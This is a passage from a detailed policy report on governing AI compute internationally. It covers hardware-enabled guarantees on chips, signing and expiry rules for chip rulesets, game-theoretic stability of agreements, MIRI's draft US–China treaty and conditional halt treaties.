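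Even this cap is hard to enforce, because each device handles only part of a training run. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, propose that every device keep a log of how many operations each device contributed to the data it holds, and attach the log to everything it sends. The receiving device adds any new entries to its own log and, where both logs list the same device, keeps the higher figure. If device A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to device B, which performs 1,000 more and sends it back, the log totals 3,000, whereas a single running count would add A's 2,000 twice and reach 5,000. The log for a million devices would take up about 30 megabytes, which is little compared with the gigabytes that chips exchange during training.

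A developer might stop at the cap and feed the half-trained model back in as if it were new data. The devices could therefore refuse outside data unless an auditor had checked it or a record showed that it was at least three months old. With a cap of 10²⁶ FLOP, a run of 10²⁷, about the size of GPT-6 Astra's, would need ten stages with nine waits between them, or at least 27 months. (Petrie and Aarne count ten waits and 30 months.)

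States would also have to trust the factories. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, by Onni Aarne and James Petrie, proposes thoroughly testing a random sample of perhaps one device in a thousand. If someone had secretly altered 1,000 devices, the sample would have a 63% chance of including at least one of them. With 10,000 altered devices, the chance would exceed 99.9%. Sampling therefore protects well against a secret frontier training run, which would need far more than 10,000 chips, but poorly against the theft of a finished model, which might need only one altered device.

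Nobody has built a complete flexHEG. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* classes it as needing research and development, and notes that no published work addresses how much the guarantee processor would slow the chip. Petrie and Aarne estimate that chips with built-in devices would displace older chips at the frontier 3.7 to 7.9 years after manufacturers begin work. If manufacturers began in January 2027, that would be between autumn 2030 and late 2034. Modified network cards could arrive sooner, but might be easier for an attacker to disconnect.

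### Signing, expiry and extension

Aarne and Petrie start with a simple configuration in which a small group of major states or blocs hold the keys and must all sign any new ruleset. Each ruleset expires after a fixed time (three months in their example), and a device with an expired ruleset locks. If the keyholders cannot all agree on a new ruleset, a majority can extend the current one.

With five keyholders, these rules allow two kinds of halt. All five can sign a ruleset that forbids frontier training and leaves other work alone, so any one state can veto this targeted halt. Any three can impose a total halt by refusing both to sign a new ruleset and to extend the old one. Every device then locks when the old ruleset expires, including those running hospital software.

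Lifting a targeted halt is also a rule change, so it needs all five states' signatures. If the ruleset that imposed the halt expired first, the devices would lock and training would not resume. One state could therefore prolong the halt indefinitely by refusing to sign a looser ruleset. To prevent this, the five states could include an end date for the halt when they first signed the ruleset, since the devices would contain secure clocks.

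#### Unanimity and the most risk-tolerant state

Requiring every state to sign stops a group of them from using the rules against another member. It also lets the state most willing to take risks decide when the rules tighten. Suppose five governments agree on the evidence but would support a halt only once the chance of a catastrophe passed 1%, 2%, 5%, 10% and 30% respectively. If all five had to sign, training would halt when the risk passed 30%, whereas it would halt at 5% if three signatures were enough.

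Adding keyholders can raise the highest of these figures but never lower it, and it slows negotiations. Smaller states would have little reason to join a system run entirely by larger ones, so Aarne and Petrie suggest giving them a single key to hold as a bloc.

#### Expiry and delay

An expiry date limits how long a chip can keep running under an old ruleset. Without one, the chip's owner could ignore a stricter ruleset by never installing it, and a government could wait until its rivals had installed the new rules and then continue under the old ones.

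Expiry dates still leave a gap. A cluster that installs a 90-day ruleset the day before the keyholders agree on a halt can keep training for almost 90 days. At 10²⁰ FLOP per second, it would perform about 7.8 × 10²⁶ operations in that time, more than three-quarters of the computation used to train GPT-6 Astra. Shorter lifetimes would narrow the gap. Aarne and Petrie suggest about a month for the first versions, mainly so that engineers can fix faults quickly. But a monthly deadline would give a dissatisfied state twelve chances a year to withhold its signature.

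#### Extension and secret exemptions

Majority extension stops a single state from blocking renewal to win concessions, but it makes cheating possible. All the keyholders could publicly sign a stricter ruleset while some of them secretly sign an extension of the old one for their own data centres. A device running on the extension could not detect that a newer ruleset existed.

The number of signatures needed for an extension determines which danger is greater. For five keyholders, the possibilities are as follows.

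| Signatures needed to extend | States that could secretly keep the old rules | States that could lock every device by refusing to sign |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 |
| 5 | 5 | 1 |

The last two columns always add up to six, so any change that makes secret extensions harder makes it easier to hold the system hostage. Fewer keyholders make both easier. With three blocs and majority extension, any two could exempt themselves without telling the third, or threaten to lock its chips. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that some might welcome this leverage if states used it to demand safer development or a fairer share of the benefits.

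Technical safeguards could reduce the cheating. Devices could report which ruleset they were running and block a return to an older one, although a government could claim that the chips in its secret data centre had been lost in transit. Each state's signing key could be kept inside a flexHEG device that numbered every signature and would not sign two conflicting rulesets. But Petrie and Aarne point out that proving a state had not signed something would require evidence from every device containing its key. A hidden copy of the key would therefore defeat the safeguard.

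### Why major powers would want a blocking share

States could drop the unanimity requirement and let any k of n votes change the rules, with more votes for larger states and perhaps some for multinational companies. Aarne and Petrie expect every major state to demand enough votes to block a change alone. Otherwise, the other states could slow a type of chip or model used mainly in one state, or threaten to do so unless that state shared its technology.

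Giving several states enough votes to block a change quickly uses up the available votes. When a change needs 10 of 15 votes, a state needs 15 − 10 + 1 = 6 to block it, so at most two states can each hold a blocking share. If the requirement rises to 11, the blocking share falls to five, and three powers with five votes each would hold all 15. At 13, the blocking share is three. The three powers could then hold three votes each and leave six for smaller states with one vote apiece, but any three of the smaller states could also block a change together. A new rule would need all three powers and at least four of the six smaller states, so it would be harder to pass than if only the three powers had to agree. The UN Security Council combines a vote threshold with great-power vetoes in a similar way.

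A state might accept being outvoted if it could not predict whether it would be in the minority, especially if it wanted a way to restrain any country that became too powerful. The Soviet Union was certain in 1946 that it would be in the minority. A country with a clear lead in AI today would be almost as certain, since it could expect the others to vote for rules that slowed it down.

Petrie and Aarne suggest a compromise in which different changes need different numbers of signatures. For instance, five states could unanimously agree that the cap on training runs must stay between 10²⁵ and 10²⁸ FLOP, and let any three of them move it within that range. Three states could then halt frontier training by lowering the cap to 10²⁵ FLOP, but could not change any other rule. Every state would know in advance the strictest cap a majority could impose.

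The list of keyholders would need the strongest protection, because a ruleset update can change who signs later updates. If four of five signatures were enough to change the list, four states could remove the fifth and end its veto.

### What still runs when the rules expire

When its ruleset expires, a device could fall back on a permanent baseline ruleset rather than lock completely. Aarne and Petrie compare this baseline to a bill of rights. It might allow any computation on a small cluster with a slow connection to the outside, and any job the authorities had already approved, such as running a particular model with particular safeguards.

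With a fallback, hospitals and businesses could keep using approved models after a ruleset expired, while large training runs stopped. A refusal to sign would then produce something close to a targeted halt. The keyholders might not need a separate way to extend old rulesets. A state might also be more willing to give up its veto over new rules, because it could reject them and operate under the fallback instead. Aarne and Petrie still doubt that a major state would accept losing frontier research indefinitely.

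The baseline has to be permanent to protect users, so any mistakes in it are permanent too. If engineers found a flaw, they could not force owners to install a repair. A model that seemed safe when the authorities approved it might later prove dangerous. A state that could approve jobs alone could exempt its own work from the international rules. The limit on cluster size is also hard to choose, because the baseline would permit the training that states want to stop if the limit were too high, and would give users little protection if it were too low.

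States could also reassure users with a ratchet, under which rules can only become looser. They could create one by making updates voluntary, since owners would install only the updates that gave them more freedom. Aarne and Petrie think a ratchet could suit the period after a serious accident. Governments would first ban all computation above a moderate size, then add exceptions as they learned what was safe.

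Combining a ratchet with a unanimity rule shifts power from risk-tolerant states to cautious ones. The halt is already in place, so any state can keep it there by refusing to sign, and the most cautious keyholder decides when training resumes. Governments could not tighten the rules again if they had loosened them too far. Better training methods could also make computations below the original limit dangerous, and the new devices would not restrain older chips.

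### Blocs that can switch off each other's chips

Aarne and Petrie also consider a simpler arrangement, in which each bloc could disable much of the others' AI computing power by withholding operating licences. They do not expect blocs to do this regularly, but a country that was falling behind could use the threat to make the leader slow down or share its technology. They liken it to a less destructive version of a proposal by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, in which states deter each other from racing ahead by threatening to sabotage each other's AI projects.

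With the two keys on a Thor missile, either keyholder could stop the launch by refusing. When blocs A and B license each other's chips, A's refusal stops B's chips, but A's keep running until B retaliates. The timing of the licences could then decide who gains. If the licences for B's chips expire on the first of the month and those for A's on the fifteenth, A can stop B's chips and train alone for two weeks. The licences would need to expire together for the threat to be equal.

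American companies own most of the world's AI computing power, so the United States would also give up far more than China if each country let the other shut down its chips. The American government would have to value the safety of a mutual halt enough to make up the difference.

A narrower version would give each bloc a veto only over training runs that went beyond the current frontier, or over much larger deployments of existing models. This would not affect ordinary computing, but the devices would have to identify which runs were subject to the veto, which is harder than checking a licence.

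The leading state would probably prefer to keep its lead and promise that its AI would not threaten others' sovereignty, for example by undermining their nuclear deterrents. A rival might reasonably refuse this offer, because by the time an unforeseen weapon appeared, it could be too far behind to respond. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* identifies politics as the main obstacle to remote disablement and notes that even the International Atomic Energy Agency cannot remotely switch off a country's nuclear plants.

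### When breaking the agreement would pay

A state that joins a flexHEG agreement might secretly break it. Aarne and Petrie use a simple game between two powers to estimate when this would be worthwhile. If both keep the agreement, each receives a payoff of 1. If one breaks it, the other abandons it on finding out, and the two race. The loser of the race receives 0, and both receive 0 if there is a catastrophe.

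Let W be the value of winning the race, d the probability that the race ends in catastrophe, and p the probability that the first side to break the agreement would win if there were no catastrophe. The expected payoffs are:

- W(1 − d)p for the side that breaks the agreement first
- W(1 − d)(1 − p) for the other side

Neither side gains by breaking the agreement if W(1 − d)p is less than 1. Aarne and Petrie take W = 1.5 and d = 10% as reasonable values. They base d partly on a 2023 survey of 2,778 machine-learning researchers, whose median estimate was at least a 5% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. They assume that an uncontrolled race would be more dangerous. With these values, the agreement holds if p is below 1 ÷ (1.5 × 0.9), or about 74%.

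| Value of winning (W) | Chance of catastrophe (d) | Agreement holds if the first to break it has a chance of winning below |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 5% | 70% |
| 1.5 | 10% | 74% |
| 1.5 | 20% | 83% |
| 2 | 10% | 56% |
| 2 | 33% | 75% |
| 3 | 10% | 37% |

The result depends heavily on W. Aarne and Petrie estimate that W would be between 2 and 10 for a state that valued territory and resources in proportion to their size. At W = 3 and d = 10%, a state would benefit from breaking the agreement even without a head start, because a 50% chance of winning exceeds the 37% needed.

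Some of the published thresholds are wrong. The main text gives the limit on p as 75%, but at that value the payoff from breaking the agreement is 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.75 = 1.0125, slightly more than the payoff from keeping it. It also describes W as at least 1.5, when it should be at most 1.5, as in the appendix. Petrie and colleagues repeat both figures in their summary.

The appendix makes a larger error about when an agreement would be safe however great the head start. It gives the condition as d > 1/W, but the payoffs imply d > 1 − 1/W. The published formula therefore sets the threshold too high for W = 1.5 (67% instead of 33%) and too low for W = 3 (33% instead of 67%). With W = 3, a 40% chance of catastrophe and a 90% chance of winning, a state would expect 3 × 0.6 × 0.9 = 1.62 from breaking an agreement that the formula classes as safe.

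#### Joining in the first place

The same comparison applies to a state deciding whether to join. Aarne and Petrie suggest that even a country with an 80% chance of winning might join. But with W = 1.5 and d = 10%, that country would expect 1.08 from racing and 1 from joining. At the same W, it would join on equal terms only if it put the chance of catastrophe above about 17%.

The rival could still persuade the leader to cooperate. With a 20% chance of winning, the rival expects only 0.27 from racing. Together the two sides expect 1.35 from racing and 2 from cooperating, so the rival could offer the leader concessions worth a little over 0.08 and still be much better off. The difficulty is finding something the leader wants that the rival can transfer.

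#### What the model leaves out

Aarne and Petrie recognise that losing to a rival state is probably better than extinction. If losing were worth 0.3 instead of 0, the limit on p would fall from 74% to about 68%, making the agreement somewhat less stable. They also note that real violations range from refusing an inspection to running a secret data centre, whereas the model allows only full compliance or complete collapse. A state with an overwhelming lead could also slow down and take fewer risks, which would make breaking the agreement more attractive.

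Suspicion could do more damage than any of these. The test assumes that each side expects the other to comply. Suppose p is 70%, below the limit of 74%. Breaking the agreement first is worth 0.945, and complying while the other side breaks it is worth 0.405. A state that saw a 10% chance that its rival was secretly violating the agreement would expect 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.405 = 0.94 from complying, slightly less than from breaking it. If rapid detection reduced p to 55%, the state would keep complying until it put that chance at about 66%.

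The model also has only two players and no voting rule, so it cannot show whether three, four or five signatures should be enough to halt training. It can still help show whether two powers would keep an agreement.

### Verification without enforcement

FlexHEG devices could report what the chips were doing and leave the response to governments. Aarne and Petrie think an agreement based on verification alone would probably be more stable than one with enforced rules, if it addressed the dangers that led states to agree to it.

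Their reason is that enforced rules can give a violator a head start. Under verification alone, every state's chips remain unlocked, so a state that detects a violation can start racing immediately, which keeps the violator's chance of winning close to 50%. With enforced rules, a state that finds a way to unlock its own chips can train while the rules still restrict its rivals' chips. If changing the rules requires its signature, it can also veto the update that would unlock those chips. With W = 1.5 and d = 10%, a violator with a 55% chance of winning expects 0.74, so it does better by complying. If its rivals' locked chips raise its chance to 80%, it expects 1.08 and does better by cheating.

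Enforced rules also have advantages over verification. No state could abandon them overnight, although one that makes chips could leave gradually by producing some without the devices. The rules would still restrict smuggled chips. If verification collapsed, states would have large amounts of unrestricted computing power ready to use, which could set off a very fast race. Enforcement would also be more stable if a few hours of forbidden computation could give one state a decisive advantage, but Aarne and Petrie did not find such a quick advantage plausible when they wrote.

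Much current work concentrates on verification. IFP's *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification* presents enforcement as an optional feature of the verification devices, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes six layers of verification for rules on large-scale AI. In November 2026, a group of Chinese and Western researchers considered how the two leading AI powers could check each other's commitments. Shih, Song and colleagues (2026), in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, divide the methods into oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based, and caution that they vary in maturity.

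Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes a pilot that the engineering firm is building on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips. The pilot taps the network and recomputes work to check it. A rack is far smaller than a frontier cluster, but the pilot uses chips already on the market and needs no new signing system.

Petrie and colleagues also describe a middle option, in which an owner commits its own chips to a rule for a fixed time and cannot cancel early. Two governments could each lock their chips against frontier training for 90 days, on condition that the other did the same, and confirm each other's locks remotely. If both promised to renew 30 days before expiry, a missed renewal would give the other side a month's warning. Either government could end the halt by letting its own commitment lapse, and neither would need a foreign signature to resume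 training.

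## The draft US–China agreement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute

States that wanted to halt training before new chips were ready would have to rely on treaty law and inspectors. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) have drafted such a treaty. They argue that building superintelligence with present methods would probably kill everyone. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out fifteen articles for the United States and China to lead and other countries to join. The researchers do not expect governments to adopt the draft soon, and they describe its numbers as best guesses.

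Under the draft, either the United States or China could prevent a large training run from starting in any member state, but either could probably also cancel an order to pause a run in its own territory.

### The limits

The draft defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, but it sets its limits by scale.

| Activity | Rule |
|---|---|
| Training run above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
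| Training run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | Needs approval and monitoring |
| Training run below 10²² FLOP | Allowed without approval |
| Post-training run above 10²³ FLOP | Banned |
| Cluster above 16 H100-equivalents | Must be in a declared, monitored facility |

An H100-equivalent is the computing speed of one Nvidia H100 chip. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals own that many. A cluster of that size would need about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴.

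These limits are far below current practice. Training GPT-6 Astra took almost 1,000 times as much computation as the ban allows, and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 had already used three times the limit by 2025. Scher and colleagues set the ban low because nobody knows what scale is dangerous and because better methods keep making smaller training runs more powerful.

Any training of a model that existed before the agreement counts as post-training. OpenAI could keep running GPT-6 Astra, but could not modify it with a run of more than 10²³ FLOP. The draft has no rule for adding up successive runs on the same model. A developer might therefore split a large run into many smaller ones, though any above 10²² FLOP would still need approval.

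Under the draft agreement, unauthorised training that breaks the limits legally counts as an attempt to build superintelligence, whatever its real purpose, and states may use force against such attempts.

### Two powers in charge

The Executive Council would set policy and the budget. It would begin with two members, the United States and China, and act only when both agreed. Below it, the Coalition Technical Body would register chips, monitor training and order pauses. Its head, the Director-General, would serve for four years. Each Council member could veto the technical body's decisions.

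MIRI's earlier proposal, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, is closer to majority rule. Its 15-member council consists of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected states. Most decisions need a simple majority, so the United States and China could be outvoted even if they voted together. Scher and colleagues say they chose the later design because of "underlying geopolitical realities" and because it is faster when fewer states need to agree.

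The draft lets one power act alone on some decisions and lets either block others.

| Decision | Who takes it | If the United States and China disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Start a run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | US and Chinese inspectors | The run does not start |
| Pause a run | Technical body | Either can probably cancel the pause |
| Resume a paused run | Technical body | Either can probably keep it paused |
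| Tighten limits for 30 days | Director-General | The tighter limits probably stand |
| Keep them tighter after 30 days | Executive Council | The old limits return |
| Inspect a suspected site | Executive Council | No inspection |
| Find that a state broke the agreement | Executive Council | No finding |
| Use force against a suspected project | Any member state | The action can go ahead |

Disagreement could also disable the technical body. Both powers must agree on its budget and each new Director-General, and the draft provides for no acting head or fallback budget. China and Russia have used a similar gap to keep the UN from appointing experts to monitor the sanctions on Iran.

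### A run of 5 × 10²³ FLOP in the United States

Suppose an American company wants to train a new model with 5 × 10²³ FLOP, half the ban's threshold, on 1,000 H100-equivalents in a declared data centre. At the speeds Scher and colleagues assume, the run would take about six days.

The United States must first report the run to the technical body, with all training code and data and an estimate of the total computation. The technical body's staff examine the data under supervision and can refuse the run if they do not get enough access. They also approve in advance any small changes the company may make during training.

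American and Chinese inspectors then check at the data centre that the code uses only techniques on an approved list. Both must approve the run in writing, and either may refuse or demand changes. The draft sets no deadline and does not require reasons, so China can block the run by not answering. In MIRI's earlier version, 30 days without an answer counted as approval, although the agency could extend the period by giving notice.

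If the company instead wanted to spend the same computation on improving an existing model, it would exceed the post-training limit fivefold and need an exemption. The technical body can grant exemptions for activities such as safety evaluations and medical technology, but either the United States or China can veto them.

Once training starts, the technical body may monitor the run and ask for saved copies of the model. If it finds worrying abilities, it can order a pause until it considers the run safe.

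#### Whether Washington could cancel the pause

Article III gives each Council member "veto power over decisions by the CTB", the technical body. It makes no exception for pauses and, unlike the Chemical Weapons Convention's rule on challenge inspections, does not exclude a member from decisions about its own case. Scher and colleagues write in their notes that any Council member can veto the technical body's rapid decisions. MIRI's *Summary* of the draft also describes the veto as covering the body's decisions in general.

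A lawyer for China could make three arguments against an American veto over pauses. First, another paragraph of Article III mentions a veto only over the technical body's "recommendations", and an order to pause is not a recommendation. Second, the clauses on exemptions and on changing the limits refer to the veto, while the clause on pauses does not. Third, Article I forbids members to permit activities that materially advance towards superintelligence, so cancelling a justified pause might break the agreement.

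The American case is stronger because a general veto over decisions applies without being repeated in every clause. Washington could probably cancel the pause, and the company could finish its run three days later.

China would have few ways to stop an American training run once it had begun. The draft requires approval from China's inspector only before training begins, and it has no procedure for withdrawing that approval. The draft also envisages chips that the Council could disable remotely, but that would need American consent. China could still refuse to approve later American runs, and fear of this might deter Washington from using its veto.

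The veto also makes it risky for the United States to accept a pause. Resuming the run would require another decision by the technical body, which China could veto too. If the United States let the pause stand while experts examined the model, it might be unable to end the pause later, so it would have a reason to cancel it immediately. Drafters could remove this incentive by requiring both powers to agree before a pause is overturned, and by having each pause expire on a set date unless both renew it.

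Small runs leave little time for any of this. The same run would take about 14 hours on 10,000 chips and less than an hour and a half on 100,000. So under limits this low, prior approval matters much more than the power to pause.

#### The director's 30 days

The Director-General can change the limits immediately if waiting would create a security risk. The change lasts 30 days and then lapses unless both powers approve it.

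Suppose the Director-General lowers the ban's threshold from 10²⁴ to 10²³ FLOP on the third day of the American run. The run has already used about 2.6 × 10²³ FLOP, and the draft does not exempt training under way, so the United States would have to stop it. Lowering the threshold would therefore have the same effect as a pause, but would be better protected against a veto.

That protection is uncertain. Article III provides that such changes "remain in effect for thirty days", which suggests that neither power can cancel them sooner. But in a reply to critics, MIRI describes them as effective for 30 days "unless the Council objects". A treaty would have to settle which version is right, because an emergency power is of little use if the affected state can cancel it in an hour.

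After 30 days, Washington could restore the old limit by refusing to approve the new one. But the draft does not stop the Director-General from making the same change again the next day. Both powers must agree to dismiss the Director-General, so a Director-General with China's support might try to keep a temporary limit in force indefinitely. Washington would presumably respond with its general veto, and the two sides would again argue over what the veto covers.

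### Disputes, force and withdrawal

A state accused of breaking the agreement must acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. By then the six-day run would be almost over. After that, the accuser can ask the Council for help, including a challenge inspection.

Scher and colleagues modelled the draft's challenge inspections on those in the Chemical Weapons Convention but reversed the default, so that an inspection requires the consent of both the United States and China. Either country could therefore block inspections of its own suspected sites or an ally's. The inspected state must also approve the inspectors, and the draft limits challenge inspections to 20 a year in each country.

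Each power could also block any formal finding against itself. The Council can call for sanctions or order a violator to give up hardware only if both members agree. The draft would therefore let the United States and China keep the kind of veto over punishment that the Soviet Union refused to give up in 1946.

The draft agreement allows individual states to use force. Any member with credible evidence that someone is trying to build superintelligence in breach of the agreement may take "Protective Actions", which range from cyber sabotage to military strikes on data centres. Except in emergencies, it must first try measures such as sanctions. The action must be proportionate, and the state must explain it publicly and stop once the threat has gone. Other members promise not to retaliate. The Council reviews the action afterwards, but if the United States or China took it, that country could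 block a finding that it had acted wrongly.

The presumption about unauthorised training makes this permission very broad. A run of 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about 1/900 the size of GPT-6 Astra's, could count as an attempt to build superintelligence. The American run in the example would be harder to attack lawfully because it had approval and stayed below the normal limit. If the veto of the pause was valid, China would therefore have to rely on the general duty in Article I.

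The legal basis is also doubtful. The draft appeals to the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, but that article concerns armed attack, which does not include training an AI model. Countries outside the agreement would not have promised to tolerate strikes on their territory. Scher and colleagues argue that states would act in their own defence regardless of any treaty, and that explicit rules would strengthen deterrence and limit abuse.

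The draft agreement lets a state withdraw if extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests, but the state must give 12 months' notice, compared with 90 days under the Chemical Weapons Convention. During that year it must hand over or disable all its covered clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment. The United States, whose companies own most of the world's AI computing power, would have to give up most of the chips its AI industry depends on. A government that had decided to leave might well refuse to comply, and the remaining members would then have to choose between accepting its departure and using force.

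Scher and colleagues mention stronger barriers to withdrawal that they left out of the draft. American and Chinese officials could install kill switches that let either country permanently shut down the other's clusters. Chips could require licences from several states, or the two countries could move important data centres to third countries that could seize them. Each measure would make withdrawal harder by making membership more dangerous for a state that did not trust its partners.

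### Finding the chips

States cannot verify a halt until they know where the chips are. The draft gives each member 120 days to find every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents, move it into a declared facility and register it with the technical body. Members must then update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving chips. Owners could keep their chips, and large data centres could stay where they are.

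The deadline conflicts with the draft's appendix. Scher and colleagues expect domestic authorities to register clusters of 10,000 or more chips on the first day, those of 1,000 by day 10 and those of 100 by day 100, but clusters of 16 only in the second year. A state could therefore miss the deadline for its smallest clusters without trying to cheat.

Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI has identified the facilities housing only 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, which leaves about 17 million at unidentified locations. Epoch AI looked only for large sites and used public sources, so governments with sales records and spies should be able to locate more. More is known about who owns the chips. Epoch AI could not trace 4.5 million of them to a particular company, but it attributed 1.12 million of those to China. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace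 many of the rest, though roughly a million would still be unaccounted for.

Small sites are the hardest to find because they look like ordinary buildings. A facility with 10,000 H100-equivalents needs unusually large cooling equipment for a building of its size. One with 1,000 can use the same kind of chillers as a hotel or supermarket, and one with 100 fits in a 12-metre shipping container. The draft's limit of 16 H100-equivalents is less than 1/600 of the size at which satellites can reliably detect a facility.

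What a hidden site could do depends heavily on its size. The following times use the speeds that Scher and colleagues assume.

| H100-equivalents at the site | Time to reach the ban (10²⁴ FLOP) | Time to match GPT-6 Astra (10²⁷ FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 117 days | 320 years |
| 1,000 | 12 days | 32 years |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | 3.2 years |
| 100,000 | 2.8 hours | 117 days |

A hidden cluster of 1,000 chips could break the ban in less than two weeks but would be useless for matching today's frontier models. The low limit therefore gives inspectors a large margin for error. A hidden site with 100,000 chips would be much more serious. Koopmanschap and Barten think such a site would be hard to conceal, but they cannot rule out the possibility.

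Better training methods would shrink the margin. If they kept cutting the computation needed by a factor of three each year, then after five years a training run of about seven weeks on 1,000 chips could match GPT-6 Astra's abilities. This is the main reason the draft restricts research as well as hardware.

### Checking that training has stopped

Inspectors can most easily confirm that a chip is idle when it has no power. If the technical body cannot tell what a declared cluster is doing, the draft requires the owner to switch it off and let inspectors confirm that it stays off. Either the United States or China could probably veto that order too.

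Most chips would keep running existing models, so inspectors would also have to distinguish this work from training. They could measure power, heat and network traffic, install tamper-proof cameras, and rerun a sample of declared jobs to compare the results. The technical body could also require slow connections between chips. With 2025 methods, training needed much faster connections than running a finished model, so a cluster with slow connections could still serve customers but would be poor for training.

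Military and intelligence sites could receive lighter inspections with more automated checks. Governments would probably insist on this, but it would weaken verification in the places where a state could most easily run a secret project.

The technical body must give the United States and China everything it learns, unfiltered, and each country would run its own verification through its intelligence services, so neither would have to trust the body's judgement. This partly makes up for the veto over inspections. China could not force an inspection of a suspected American site, but it could use satellites, informants and the technical body's records to decide whether to remain in the agreement. The draft offers whistleblowers asylum and forbids members from punishing them.

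The November 2026 study by Shih and colleagues, published by the Safe AI Forum, draws on past cooperation to explain how to turn general goals into concrete claims that another country can test. The draft similarly replaces "no superintelligence" with "no run above 10²⁴ FLOP". Shih and colleagues treat their methods as complementary, which suits the draft's combination of inspectors and chip measurements.

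Practical arrangements acceptable to both sides would still need more research and testing, and the involvement of public authorities and industry. Shih and colleagues also want the two countries to develop verification tools in a way both can trust, since neither is likely to rely on a device that only the other has examined.

Cryptography might reduce how much inspectors need to see. Dong argues in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, a commentary on Tsinghua University's website, that developers can already prove to outsiders that something happened without revealing a model's weights or data. Such a proof could reassure China about a declared American run, but it would reveal nothing about an undeclared cluster. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) warns that evaders could use published verification research as a guide, and that others could use the tools to cause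 harm.

### Objections and replies

Countries outside the agreement could keep training, and Scher and colleagues accept that this would defeat the agreement. They estimate that an American halt alone might gain six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a US–Chinese halt without global enforcement would probably gain a couple of years. MIRI argues that a coalition of both powers and their close allies would control almost all production of advanced chips. It could deny chips to outsiders, whose existing stock would wear out, and offer supervised computing power to countries that joined. This argument is convincing for countries that depend on imported chips, but weaker for a state that already has a large hidden stock or finds a training method that needs few chips.

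Countries that joined would have little say. A large run in Britain would need approval from American and Chinese inspectors, but Britain would have no vote on runs in either country. The Council could invite other countries to its debates, and its two members could agree to admit more members. The two could also amend the agreement for everyone without the other countries' consent. Scher and colleagues reply that power over AI is already concentrated in two countries and that any agreement needs both. That explains why the two would want vetoes, but it gives other countries no reason to accept the arrangement beyond access to chips and fear of superintelligence.

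Taiwan is the most difficult case because it makes most of the world's advanced chips and China claims it. Scher and colleagues point out that Taiwan accepts nuclear inspections without belonging to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, through an arrangement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency. They suggest a similar arrangement for AI. China has no special veto in the nuclear agency, but under the draft it would share control of the body monitoring Taiwan's factories.

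Critics have objected that the research bans would restrict ideas as well as machines. The draft covers research on methods that make general AI much more capable or cheaper to train, training spread across many small sites, and more efficient AI chips. It does not cover applications such as medical diagnosis. Scher and colleagues agree that banning research is normally a bad idea, but argue that limits on computation would otherwise fail. By one estimate, a single invention, the transformer design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of about seven, equal to roughly two years of ordinary progress.

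Scher and colleagues think the draft's research ban is enforceable because the leading AI companies employ only about 5,000 technical staff, whom officials could interview and whose jobs they could track. They concede that a few people with ordinary computers could pursue a different approach unnoticed. The draft also assumes that models already in use cannot do much of the banned research themselves, a judgement made in August 2025, more than a year before GPT-6 Astra. If current models can substantially speed up AI research, inspectors would have to monitor the use of existing models as well as look for new training, which would be more intrusive.

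Critics also fear that governments could use the monitoring of researchers and data centres to strengthen authoritarian rule. Scher and colleagues acknowledge the danger but think the alternative is worse, because a superintelligence that obeyed its owners could give one to ten people control of the world's most powerful technology. As safeguards, they suggest narrow powers, transparency and control by several states. Under the draft, however, neither of the two states in charge could be outvoted if it abused the system at home.

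The largest drawback would be forgoing the benefits of more capable AI, perhaps for decades. The United States would also give up its lead, and companies and financial markets would suffer losses. Scher and colleagues answer that many experts put the chance of extinction at around 10%, and that no government would accept such a risk from a nuclear plant. They write that a five-year pause might reduce the danger substantially but might not be long enough to learn how to control superintelligence.

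This argument depends on governments accepting the paper's estimate of the risk. In a 2023 survey of researchers at leading AI conferences, 38% saw at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as extinction if AI came to outperform people at every task. A government that thought the danger much smaller, or expected to control superintelligence first, would have little reason to sign. Abecassis, a co-author, compares the agreement to a defensive military coalition, which former enemies have sometimes formed against an urgent common threat. The comparison doesn't explain how the US and Chinese governments would come to see AI as such a threat.

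Scher and colleagues therefore suggest building up to the full agreement through joint declarations, hotlines and advance notice of large training runs. Lim and Kok (2026) report in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* that American and Chinese officials have discussed a similar step, a system for reporting AI incidents that threaten national security. The system would not give either country a veto over the other's training.

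## Treaties that halt training when a danger sign appears

The US–China draft fixes its limits before anyone knows which runs are dangerous. A conditional treaty would instead let training continue until a danger sign appeared, and then oblige states to stop it. This sign, called a halt trigger, is an event or measurement specified in advance in the treaty. A government that thinks the danger is remote could sign such a treaty more easily than a ban, because it would expect never to have to stop. But the signatories would have to agree, in the middle of a crisis, that the sign had appeared.

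### The Conditional AI Safety Treaty

In November 2024, Otto Barten of the non-profit Existential Risk Observatory proposed a Conditional AI Safety Treaty in *Time*. It built on "if-then commitments", which Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and other researchers had recommended that year. These are promises that take effect if a model shows an ability on a list of red lines. Under the treaty, the signatories, including at least the United States and China, would halt potentially unsafe training within their borders once AI came too close to escaping human control.

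A fuller version followed in March 2025 from Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*. It would work in three steps:

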